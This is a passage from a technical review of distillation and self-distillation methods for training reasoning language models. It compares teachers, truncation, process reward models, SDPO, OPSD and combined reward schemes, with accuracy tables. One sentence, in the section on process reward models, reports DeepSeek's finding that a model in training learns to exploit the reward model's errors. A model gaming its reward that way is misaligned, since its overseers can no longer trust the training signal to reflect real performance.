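This test measures whether the teacher can eventually reach the right result, but distillation uses the teacher's scores on each token along the way. A teacher that continues with 54 for a page before correcting the mistake would pass, but its scores on that page would still reward the student for continuing with it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

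### Remedies and their measured gains

The table shows gains in average accuracy over standard on-policy distillation, in percentage points, with one figure for each pair of models. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Tested by | Gain | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping every rollout at 4,096 tokens | Xu and colleagues | +2.4, +4.2 | Nothing extra |
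| Training on the first 20%, weighted by overlap | Zu and colleagues | +1.9, +4.8, +5.3 | Complete rollouts |
| Using only the start of wrong answers | Wang and colleagues | +2.1, +2.3, +2.7 | A checker |
| Rewriting the rollout | Jiang and colleagues | +1.6, +2.1 | A second answer, written by the teacher |
| Rewriting the rollout | Xu and colleagues | −10.0, −10.5 | The same |
| Handing the text to the teacher midway | Xu and colleagues | +3.0, +5.7 | The teacher running during generation |
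| Adapting the teacher | Zhang and colleagues | +0.8, +3.0, +3.8 | A checker and a reinforcement-learning run |

**Cutting rollouts short.** A fixed limit on rollout length is the remedy that takes the least compute, because the student generates less text, but its results are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues' gains come from the best of four limits. In Zu and colleagues' comparison, an existing method with a fixed limit changed the average by +0.4, −0.6 and +1.5 points. Wang and colleagues, who used a self-teacher, compared a fixed limit with training on full answers. The limit was 4.1 points worse for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.2 points worse for a 4-billion-parameter model and no different for an 8-billion-parameter model.

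One reason may be that a fixed limit also removes good supervision from correct answers. Wang and colleagues keep correct answers whole and cut only the wrong ones. To choose the cut, they compute the teacher's average entropy up to each position for correct and wrong answers. The two averages are almost equal at first, and the cut falls where they last cross, after which the average for wrong answers stays higher. In Qwen3-4B this crossing came at token 100. In the example group of eight answers, one of them correct, the method would keep 4,700 of the 32,000 scores. Cutting correct answers at the same point lowered accuracy, and so did leaving all answers whole. The method also uses the forward KL on correct answers and the reverse KL on wrong ones, and swapping the two made the results worse.

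Truncation misses any mistake that comes after the cut. In the example answer, a 20% limit falls at token 800, so the student gets no penalty for the mistake at token 900. Training on the opening can still help later in the answer, because a better opening changes the text the student continues from. When Zu and colleagues trained on only the first 20% of each rollout, overlap rose in the untrained remainder too. Their method needs complete rollouts to determine where 20% falls, so it doesn't save any generation time.

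**Weighting by overlap.** Within that first 20%, Zu and colleagues use a loss close to the forward KL where overlap is low and move towards the reverse KL as it rises. This pushes the student strongly towards tokens to which only the teacher gives high probability, and corrects it more selectively where both models already give high probability to the same tokens. The loss covers the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, plus an entry for the combined probability of all the others. Without this entry, rescaling the listed probabilities can hide a large disagreement, as in the earlier two-token example.

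The full method beat standard distillation for all three pairs of models. But applying the new loss to whole rollouts helped more than restricting the old loss to the first 20% of each rollout. Among the changes tested within the new loss, removing the extra entry hurt performance the most. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from comparing the two distributions more accurately rather than from avoiding unreliable text. The scores also come from each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate all of them.

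Jiang and colleagues show the teacher the student's complete answer, ask for a corrected version, and train the student on that version with the forward KL. In the example, the corrected version would contain 7 × 8 = 56 and continue from there, so the teacher would no longer have to score 3,100 tokens of faulty working. With a Qwen3-8B teacher, this method improved on standard distillation's mathematics average by 1.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter student.

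Xu and colleagues got very different results when they reran the method with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and two smaller students. The 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 30.7%, compared with 41.2% for standard distillation. They noticed that the new answers often read like edited drafts rather than attempts to solve the problem. The method itself may also contribute, because the teacher has the student's first draft in its input when it predicts each token and the student doesn't. The student may therefore learn to imitate choices that make sense only alongside the draft. The two studies also used different models, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

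Xu and colleagues let the teacher take over while the student is still writing. A handover happens when the teacher's most likely next token is one of 13 words that often signal a change of direction, such as "Wait" or "But", and none of the student's five most likely tokens is one of those words. The teacher writes that word and three more short paragraphs, then the student resumes. The rollout ends after the second handover. The student trains on the whole text, including what the teacher wrote.

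With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this raised average accuracy from 41.2% to 47.0%, compared with 45.5% for the best fixed limit. Training rollouts averaged 2,296 tokens, about half as long as in standard distillation. To measure what the teacher's paragraphs contributed, Xu and colleagues ended rollouts at the first handover point, either immediately or after the teacher had written its paragraphs. The student reached 43.5% without the teacher's text and 46.3% with it, so the text accounts for 2.8 points, more than half of the second version's gain over 41.2%.

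In a preliminary test without training, Xu and colleagues let the teacher intervene in a student's answers to 128 problems. Supplying a single word at each handover point raised accuracy from 27.7% to 35.0%, although the teacher wrote only 0.35% of the tokens. This supports the idea that the student can often complete a correction once the teacher starts it. Longer interventions raised accuracy to 42.0%, but it fell to 34.0% and then 29.5% as the teacher skipped more of the early handover points. Late intervention may be less effective, as they believe, but skipping points probably also reduced the number of interventions. The method depends on the teacher using recognizable words to change direction, and some teachers may correct a mistake without them.

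**Adapting the teacher.** Zhang and colleagues train the teacher before distillation and leave the distillation step unchanged. They cut student answers at random points and use reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for reaching the right result from there. The updates apply only to the tokens the teacher writes, so it doesn't learn to imitate the student's text. After this training, the accuracy of a Qwen3-4B teacher given the first 90% of a student answer rose from 22.4% to 47.7%, and its student's average score after distillation rose from 31.5% to 35.3%.

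Extra reinforcement learning might have improved the teacher even without student prefixes, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a teacher on ordinary prompts for the same number of updates. Its student reached only 32.0%. With the DeepSeek 7B teacher, the student scored 30.2% when the teacher wasn't adapted, 32.4% when it was trained on ordinary prompts and 33.2% when it was trained on student prefixes. The advantage over ordinary training was clear in one pair and small in the other, and they didn't repeat the runs with different seeds. Anyone who can check answers could also use this compute for reinforcement learning on the student, but they didn't compare that with adapting the teacher.

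### When a stronger teacher is a worse guide

The adapted Qwen3-4B solved fewer problems on its own than the original, with accuracy falling from 61.0% to 54.4%, but its student scored 3.8 points higher than the original's student. The two teachers had the same size and architecture, so this is fairly direct evidence that solving problems and guiding a student are different skills.

A larger teacher can also help less than a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues distilled two teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student. The 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's average score by 0.6 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, a copy of the student that had been improved through reinforcement learning, raised it by 12.4 points. This matches Liu and colleagues' finding that teachers trained from the student's starting point were much more effective than ready-made ones.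 Such a teacher probably handles the student's text better because it still writes in a similar way.

A stronger teacher still helps if it can work with the student's text. Zu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B students with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teachers, one of which had received additional reinforcement learning. The teachers averaged 36.4% and 62.2% on seven benchmarks, and their students reached 24.9% and 45.3% with standard distillation.

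A trainer choosing between teachers should therefore compare both how well they complete the student's answers and how well they solve problems alone. Completion accuracy is only a rough guide to the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen and DeepSeek 7B teachers had similar leads of 9.9 and 6.9 points at the 90% cut, but standard distillation raised their students' scores by 19.0 and 0.6 points. The leads differed more at the 25% cut, where they were 20.3 and 10.7 points. The Qwen student was also a base model with much more room to improve, so a short training run with each candidate is a safer test than either number.

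## Making a dense signal without a stronger teacher

A developer whose model is already the best available has no teacher to distil from. Dense feedback then has to come from people, from a checker, from the environment in which the model acts or from the model itself. Any of these can supply a score for every step or token, but they differ in how much new information they bring:

| Source of the scores | New information | What the model already had |
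|---|---|---|
| People who mark each step | One judgement per step | The attempt |
| Extra rollouts from each step | One verdict per rollout | The text of the rollouts |
| The model, shown one of its successful answers | The verdicts that picked out the success | The answer, which it wrote itself |
| The model, shown an error message | The message | The knowledge needed to interpret it |
| The model, shown a reference solution | The solution | The knowledge needed to follow it |

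### Scoring each step

A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether the latest step in a partial answer is sound. The best-known early example is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written mathematics solutions, and a PRM trained on those labels chose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem. It chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final results. The experiment used the PRM to choose among finished solutions and did not test it as a reward for training.

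The labels brought in new information, but *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls them prohibitively expensive to collect. A cheaper method has the student finish its answer several times from each step and uses the share of successes as that step's score. With 20 steps in the example answer and eight continuations from each, the student writes about 320,000 tokens, as many as in 80 complete answers. The scores are still rough, because if a sound step leaves the student with a 1/8 chance of success, all eight continuations fail 34% of the time and the step scores zero. If the trainer already knows that the right result is 612, the 160 verdicts add no information about that result, but they do measure how often the student reaches it from each step.

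DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model described three difficulties with PRMs. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to judge, because automatic labels are unreliable and human ones are costly. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the PRM's errors, so developers have to keep retraining the PRM. DeepSeek concluded that PRMs help to rank answers or guide a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit didn't justify the extra computation. In Gernitis's runs, too, a line-by-line reward did worse than the outcome reward, though training with it eventually collapsed because of how the algorithm summed the scores.

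### How SDPO rereads an attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, dispense with the separate reward model. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), relies on a model often being able to spot its own mistake once it has seen the consequences:

1. Sample a group of answers to a problem from the current model.
2. Check each answer and keep the feedback. For a program, this might be a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused it.
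3. Write a longer prompt for each answer. It contains the problem, a successful answer from the group if there is one, and otherwise the error output. It ends with an instruction to solve the problem correctly.
4. Run the model over the original attempt again, this time after the longer prompt. The model writes nothing new, but its probabilities for each next token change.
5. Train the model, given only the original problem, to match the revised probabilities.

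If $f$ is the feedback, the score for a possible next token $v$ is

$$A_t(v)=\log_2\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This is the token score from on-policy distillation, with the better-informed copy of the model as teacher. SDPO computes it for the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest into one entry. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that n should not be included. The scores were close to zero except around the tokens that set the end of the range.

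The teacher can't just use the student's latest parameters. When it did, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged, whereas a frozen teacher reached 48.8% and slowly updated teachers reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

### What SDPO gained on code

Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the 131 programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6 before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Its final lead of 7.6 points is about ten problems and held across three random seeds.

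These numbers don't measure how well the model would solve new problems. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the same 131 problems were used for training and evaluation, with half of the tests hidden during training. GRPO was also evaluated on the problems it trained on, so the comparison fairly measures how fast each method learns a fixed set of problems.

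Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw:

| Feedback shown to the teacher | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful answer | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Error output and a successful answer | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding error output to the successful answers raised the student's accuracy by 5.7 points but hardly changed the teacher's. The error output probably matters most on problems that no attempt has solved, where a teacher may be unable to write a correct program but can still identify which lines failed.

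A test on single problems supports this. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems on which the base model had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts, and trained on each one separately. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. An outcome reward would have given no update before the first success. The test included only problems that at least one of the methods had solved, so the percentages overstate how often the methods would succeed on problems this hard.

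### A teacher that has read the solution

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a method from Zhao and colleagues, the student writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens from the problem alone. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model whose prompt also includes a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, but it only computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer. Training reduces the divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions over the whole vocabulary. No checker grades the answers, and many of them stop before reaching a result.

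The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, using each method's best checkpoint:

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 28.8% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| 4 billion | 48.3% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| 8 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |

OPSD and GRPO are within a point of each other at every size. They differ more in how many tokens they generate. With OPSD, the 4-billion-parameter model matched GRPO using 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens. That reduction doesn't translate directly into time saved. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation by Robert and Qader (2026), cites a comparison at an equalized budget in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2. The problems were also poorly suited to GRPO. According to Zhao and colleagues'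 online account of the work, more than half of GRPO's batches soon had no variation in reward, so they produced no update.

OPSD doesn't need a stronger model to score tokens, but in these experiments it still depended on one. A more powerful language model had written the reasoning in the reference solutions, which came from a public dataset. OPSD therefore changed how the student received that model's information. The solutions helped more as context for a teacher than as text for the student to imitate, at least for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

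A reference solution helps only if the model can follow it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this explains the weaker result at 1.7 billion parameters. A later version of the paper reported a better result at that size, with accuracy on AIME 2025 rising from 36.7% to 43.9%. Robert and Qader note that the 43.9% again came from the best checkpoint, and that accuracy at the end of training was 41.1%.

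### The limit on what a self-teacher can add

The data processing inequality, used earlier to bound a policy-gradient update, also limits a self-teacher. Let $Z$ be the unknown solution, $F$ the feedback and $Q$ all the teacher's scores. The trainer computes $Q$ from the problem, the rollout, the model's parameters and $F$. Everything but $F$ was available beforehand, so

$$I(Q;Z\mid x,y,\theta)\le I(F;Z\mid x,y,\theta)\le H(F\mid x,y,\theta).$$

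If the feedback is the word "wrong", the scores reveal at most one bit about the solution, however many there are.

Suppose SDPO trains on eight answers to the example problem and one is right. It shows the teacher that answer while the teacher scores the other seven. The model wrote all eight answers itself, so the only new information is which one passed. By the earlier count, this gives at most 3.2 bits about the right result. SDPO uses those bits to compute about 100 scores at each of 32,000 positions, or 3.2 million numbers.

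An error message can supply more, perhaps 300 bits by the earlier estimate. A reference solution can supply the 10 bits that identify the result and many more about the method. In both cases the extra information comes from outside the model, and the teacher can pass on only what it extracts.

The inequality describes an ideal reader who makes full use of the parameters, which a real student doesn't do. The student may write 7 × 8 = 54 even though it would answer 56 if asked directly, and a teacher told that the answer is wrong may detect the error. The teacher's scores then carry one new bit about the solution, along with arithmetic that the model could already do but didn't apply.

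### Why spreading a few bits over many tokens can help

Suppose an answer consists of 4,000 choices, each between two equally likely options, and only one choice determines whether the answer succeeds. A verdict of success or failure carries 1 bit. A policy gradient with a baseline of 1/2 always pushes the deciding choice in the right direction, but it pushes each of the other 3,999 in a random direction by the same amount. After about 4,000 answers, the accumulated useful push is as large as the accumulated noise from the other choices combined.

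A self-teacher that can identify which choice matters can apply the whole verdict to that choice, so one answer is enough. The verdict still carries only 1 bit. Locating the deciding choice takes another $\log_2 4000\approx 12$ bits, which come from what the model has already learned. A teacher that hadn't learned this would assign credit or blame to the wrong tokens. Consistent with this, SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

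Hübotter and colleagues gave SDPO and GRPO only pass-or-fail verdicts in their tests on science questions and tool use, so any advantage for SDPO had to come from making better use of the same kind of information. SDPO averaged about 70% over five subjects and two models, and GRPO about 67%, but the gain was uneven. Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% on chemistry with SDPO and at most 57.5% with GRPO, while GRPO did better on biology with both models.

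Another experiment, on LiveCodeBench, kept the feedback the same and varied how finely SDPO distributed it. One version averaged the teacher's scores into a single number for the whole answer, another scored only the most likely token at each position, and the full version scored the 100 most likely. Accuracy rose with each increase in detail, so density helped with the same teacher and information. Even the single-number version beat GRPO, which suggests that part of SDPO's gain on code comes from the richer feedback. That version can also rank failed answers against each other, while GRPO gives them all the same score.

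### A better teacher can push the student the wrong way

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, June 2026) shows that moving a student towards a better teacher with the reverse KL doesn't always improve the student.

Suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, for an average reward of 0.35. The teacher gives them 50%, 0.1% and 49.9%, for an average of 0.50. The student and teacher disagree most about the second answer, so minimizing the reverse KL mainly lowers its probability, and much of that probability moves to the third answer, which has zero reward. A natural-gradient step, which corrects for how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter, multiplies each of the student's probabilities by a power of the teacher-to-student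 ratio and rescales. With a power of 0.1, the probabilities become 15%, 34% and 51%, and the average reward falls to 0.32. A step on the forward KL instead mixes in a little of the teacher's distribution, and a 10% mixture raises the average reward to 0.365.

In this example, the student would eventually reach the teacher's policy either way. The detour matters more in real training, which stops early and often updates the teacher. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small forward-KL step always helps if the teacher is better on average, but they assume a natural gradient, a fixed set of prefixes and a student that can move directly towards the teacher.

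Their method, DistIL, uses this forward loss on student-written text. It also assigns each token some responsibility for later disagreement between student and teacher, which SDPO and OPSD don't do. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL reached 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for their run of SDPO, a lead of about two problems, and 40.5% for GRPO. The gap was clearer on science questions, where DistIL averaged 76.1% and SDPO 73.0% for Qwen3-8B after five hours. Because DistIL differs from SDPO in both the loss and the credit assignment, these comparisons don't show which change helped.

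The mathematics experiment shows more clearly why outside information matters. It used 738 problems, including many that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO did not change the model's performance, because there were no successes to reinforce. DistIL learned from reference solutions and beat the next-best method on AIME 2025 by 3.8 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning directly on the same solutions lowered most scores.

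### Targets that depend on what the student can't see

A teacher with the reference solution can make choices that the student has no basis for. Let $R$ be the solution, $\pi_R$ the teacher's distribution after reading it and $\bar\pi$ the average over the solutions that might accompany this prefix. The earlier identity for an unknown teacher applies again:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_R\|\pi_\theta)\big]=I(Y_t;R\mid x,y_{<t})+\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_\theta).$$

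Training can reduce only the last term. If half of the possible solutions begin with "Let" and half with "We", and the teacher copies the first word of the solution it has read, the mutual information is 1 bit. The best student gives each word a probability of one half and still has a loss of 1 bit, and each example still pushes it towards one word or the other.

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves that even a perfect teacher may give a signal that doesn't improve the student. For example, suppose an answer consists of ten binary choices, each made by a fair coin toss, and succeeds only if all ten match. A teacher that sees the student's finished answer can always succeed by copying the student's last choice at every position. But the student doesn't know its last choice in advance, and averaged over both possibilities, the teacher's advice is to toss a fair coin. The student already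 does this, so its success rate stays at 1 in 512.

Feng and colleagues therefore train the teacher as well, rewarding it for completing failed answers correctly and penalizing it for moving far from what the student would write. With Qwen3-1.7B, the student trained with PAST averaged 48.4% on three competition tests, compared with 42.8% for OPSD and 40.5% for GRPO, over three seeds. The methods used the same number of student updates, but PAST also had to generate the teacher's attempts, and the verdicts on those attempts gave it extra information.

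The mismatch can also appear in what a model writes. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with OPSD began to mention a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. In one answer it doubted its own calculation because "the reference solution says 'No'". Such references became more common over 100 steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the 1-bit kind of push in the "Let" and "We" example, which averages to zero over possible solutions but not over a small batch. A training set usually has only one solution per problem, so the student can also lower its loss by memorizing which solution belongs to which problem. But *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked this leakage on TauBench, a test of tool-using agents, and found no increase during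 training.

The reference solution creates a difficult trade-off because it is most useful where the student has gone most wrong. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined prefixes from failed answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The teacher with the solution recovered from 77% of them, while the student recovered from 37%. An empty reference left the rate at 37% and an unrelated one lowered it to 32%, so the gain came from the solution's content. Giving the teacher the solution therefore eases the problem of prefix failure. But the final answer alone raised recovery to 61%, and a teacher that has the answer may recover by steps that the student couldn't have justified.

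### Losing the habit of doubt

Kim and colleagues found a more general side effect. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B different amounts of help on 100 problems and counted ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its long working | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
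| An answer the model wrote after seeing the solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When given the full solution, the model wrote shorter answers and used fewer words expressing doubt, about 5 per 1,000 tokens instead of 14. That is reasonable for a model that knows the answer, but a student that copies the style without having the answer may stop checking its work.

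To test this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. In on-policy training, SDPO with full solutions lowered the same score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Penalizing the uncertainty words during GRPO also shortened answers and reduced accuracy, though less severely. The loss of expressed uncertainty is therefore a likely cause, but the penalty could have disrupted useful reasoning in other ways. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports drops for two other models in a related experiment, from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, but these amount to two and four problems out of 30.

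In OPSD, Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student diverged much more on connecting words such as "wait" and "therefore" than on mathematical tokens, and that this destabilized training. They now cap how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute to the divergence at each position.

The side effect doesn't hurt every task. On chemistry questions, SDPO shortened answers and improved accuracy, but the dataset has only six main types of question. Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems used to train Qwen3-8B. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly scored well on the training problems with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter answers began to lower its training accuracy relative to GRPO. Even after SDPO training on the full set of 14,000, the model did worse on unseen competition problems than it had before training.

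Anyone trying self-distillation should therefore test on kinds of problems that weren't in training and track answer length. Robert and Qader also recommend a run in which the teacher gets an empty or random reference. If that run improves the student just as much, the gain didn't come from the information in the reference.

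## Choosing and combining sparse and dense signals

Suppose a developer has 10,000 mathematics problems with known answers and wants a small model to solve others like them. After setting aside a few hundred problems for testing, the developer can use the rest to reward the small model directly, to reward a larger model that will later teach it, or simply as prompts for distillation. Four questions narrow the choice, in this order:

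1. Is there a teacher? Scoring the student's tokens requires the teacher's probabilities and usually a shared vocabulary. A teacher that returns only text can still write answers to imitate. With no teacher at all, the options are outcome rewards and self-distillation.
2. Does the teacher reach the accuracy the developer needs? Its size doesn't settle this, so it has to attempt the test problems. A teacher at 60% is unlikely to bring a student to 70% by imitation alone.
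3. Does the student ever succeed? The developer can sample eight answers per problem and count the problems with both right and wrong ones, since only those produce a GRPO update.
4. Is the teacher reliable on the student's text? Letting it finish the student's partial answers shows how quickly it loses its lead.

If the answer to the second question is no, the developer can use the checkable problems to improve the teacher first.

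### Training the teacher first

In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at LinkedIn and Google, argue that outcome rewards are best spent on a model that can find good solutions by exploring, and that dense supervision should then pass the result to a smaller model. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Train the teacher with GRPO on the checkable problems.
2. Train the student on the teacher's answers with the forward KL.
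3. Train the student on its own answers with the reverse KL, keeping the teacher frozen.
4. If some checkable problems are still unused, train the student on them with GRPO.

The second stage is a warm-up for the third, in which a few extreme scores could otherwise dominate the update.

The main experiment used about 17,000 mathematics problems and a Qwen3-1.7B student. The table shows accuracy without the fourth stage, averaged over 16 samples per problem:

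| How the student learned | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Distillation from the released 8B model | 71.5% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| From an 8B teacher fine-tuned on a larger model's answers | 76.9% | 22.1% | 17.6% |
| From an 8B teacher trained with GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| The same, without the forward-KL stage | 77.6% | 23.0% | 18.9% |
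| The same, without the reverse-KL stage | 76.0% | 22.4% | 19.4% |
| From a 14B teacher trained with GRPO | 78.6% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| From a 1.7B teacher trained with GRPO | 76.5% | 20.6% | 17.1% |

The gain seems to depend on a larger model doing the search, although going from 8 to 14 billion parameters brought no clear improvement. A larger teacher alone wasn't enough, since the released 8B model produced a worse student than direct GRPO. Denser feedback alone wasn't enough either. With a GRPO-trained teacher of its own size, the student scored only 0.6 points above direct GRPO on MATH-500, which is within the error.

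The ranking held in two other settings. On MATH-500, a Llama-3.1-8B student scored 59.8% with direct GRPO, 55.4% with the released 70B teacher and 62.1% with that teacher after GRPO training. On HumanEval, a programming test, a Qwen2.5-7B student scored 87.9% with direct GRPO, 87.5% with the released 32B teacher and 91.2% with that teacher after GRPO training.

To test the fourth stage, Sang and colleagues used half the problems to train the 8B teacher and distill it into the student, which then scored 75.4% on MATH-500. GRPO on the other half raised the student's score to 78.5%, while the same number of updates on the first half raised it only to 75.7%. Using all the problems for the teacher gave 79.3%, so it mattered little which model was trained on the second half.

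These comparisons use equal data but unequal compute. Direct GRPO took about 50 GPU-hours, while the route through the 8B teacher took about four times as long and also required generating 1.5 million teacher answers. Extra compute alone wouldn't have closed the gap, because running GRPO on the student for four times as long reached only 76.1%. The comparisons leave out a useful alternative, distilling from the released model first and then running GRPO on the student. That distillation doesn't need the known answers, so every problem would still be available for GRPO.

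The error estimates account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. The tables also omit the untrained student's score. Zu and colleagues measured 73.8% for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, measured 81.8% with different sampling settings. The experiment therefore ranks the routes but does not show how much any of them improved the student.

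Wang and colleagues also found less benefit from a GRPO-trained 8B teacher. Without a forward-KL stage, on-policy distillation and direct GRPO both brought a 1.7B student to 44.8% over ten mathematics benchmarks. A 4B student scored 56.0% with distillation and 57.4% with GRPO, which was already close to the teacher's 59.0%. Training the teacher first seems most useful when the teacher can reach a level of performance that the student can't reach on its own.

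### Why imitation stops at the teacher

For whole answers, on-policy distillation maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)\le 0.$$

The negative KL divergence from the teacher has a maximum of zero, which the student reaches only by matching the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher solves a problem half the time. A student that wrote only the teacher's right answers, in the same proportions, would always succeed. Yet its KL from the teacher would be 1 bit, and further training on this objective would push its success rate back towards 50%.

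The token scores also shrink to zero as the student's distribution approaches the teacher's. If the two distributions are identical and the pass rate on the running example is 1/8, all 4,000 scores are zero whether the answer is right or wrong. An outcome reward still distinguishes the one success from the seven failures.

Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An objective that includes both signals is

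$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T),$$

and its best policy is proportional to $\pi_T(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, with the KL in natural logarithms. Sang and colleagues use the same standard formula, with a reference model in place of the teacher. It multiplies the teacher's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a pass rate of 50% becomes 73% and a pass rate of 1/8 becomes 28%. With $\beta=0.5$, the 50% becomes 88%. A pass rate of zero stays at zero, because the KL term forbids answers that the teacher would never write.

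### Adding the signals or multiplying them

The simplest way to use both signals adds the answer's outcome advantage $A$ to each token's score:

$$A_t=A+c\,\log_2\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a weighted distillation loss to a policy-gradient loss and limits each token's score so that no single token can dominate.

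The weight $c$ matters because the signals can conflict. In the earlier example, the tokens "is", "54" and "and" had scores of −1, −6 and +1. Suppose this answer later corrects the product and is the only success in its group, so that $A$ is 7/8. With $c=1$, the word "is" gets a combined score of −1/8 and becomes less likely, only because the teacher would have used an equals sign. With $c=0.1$, both "is" and the wrong product, "54", get positive scores.

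*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) measures such conflicts by comparing the two parameter gradients at each token position. *GIFT* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide where to apply the teacher's guidance, and *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) weights the teacher's supervision by its predicted effect on the reward.

Wang and colleagues multiply the signals instead. Let $\rho_t$ be the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's, limited to between 1/3 and 3. Distilled RL uses

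$$A_t=w_tA,\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}\rho_t\big/\big(\prod_{s=1}^{N}\rho_s\big)^{1/N}&\text{if }A>0,\\[2pt]1&\text{if }A\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The reward now sets the direction of every update, and the teacher only changes how credit is divided among the tokens of a correct answer. If the three tokens above were the whole answer, their weights would be 0.72, 0.48 and 2.88. The wrong product would still gain probability, but much less than the token "and" would.

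Weighting wrong answers in the same way would give the largest penalties to the tokens the teacher favours. When Wang and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell by 8.8 points for the 4B student and 6.4 points for a 1.5B student. Removing the division by the geometric mean lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points.

Each student trained on DAPO-17K, a set of mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. The teacher was the 8B model that averaged 59.0%.

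| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.3% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 56.0% | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 44.8% | 36.9% |
| Both, added with equal weight | 56.4% | 44.9% | 36.5% |
| Distilled RL | 59.0% | 46.5% | 40.0% |

Adding the signals with equal weight hardly helped. Equal weighting may be a poor choice, or the teacher may be a poor one for the DeepSeek student, which comes from another model family. With a 7B Nemotron teacher, that student reached 38.8% with distillation, 39.5% with the sum and 40.3% with Distilled RL. The sum then beat either signal alone, and Distilled RL's lead over it shrank to less than a percentage point, though none of these figures has an error bar.

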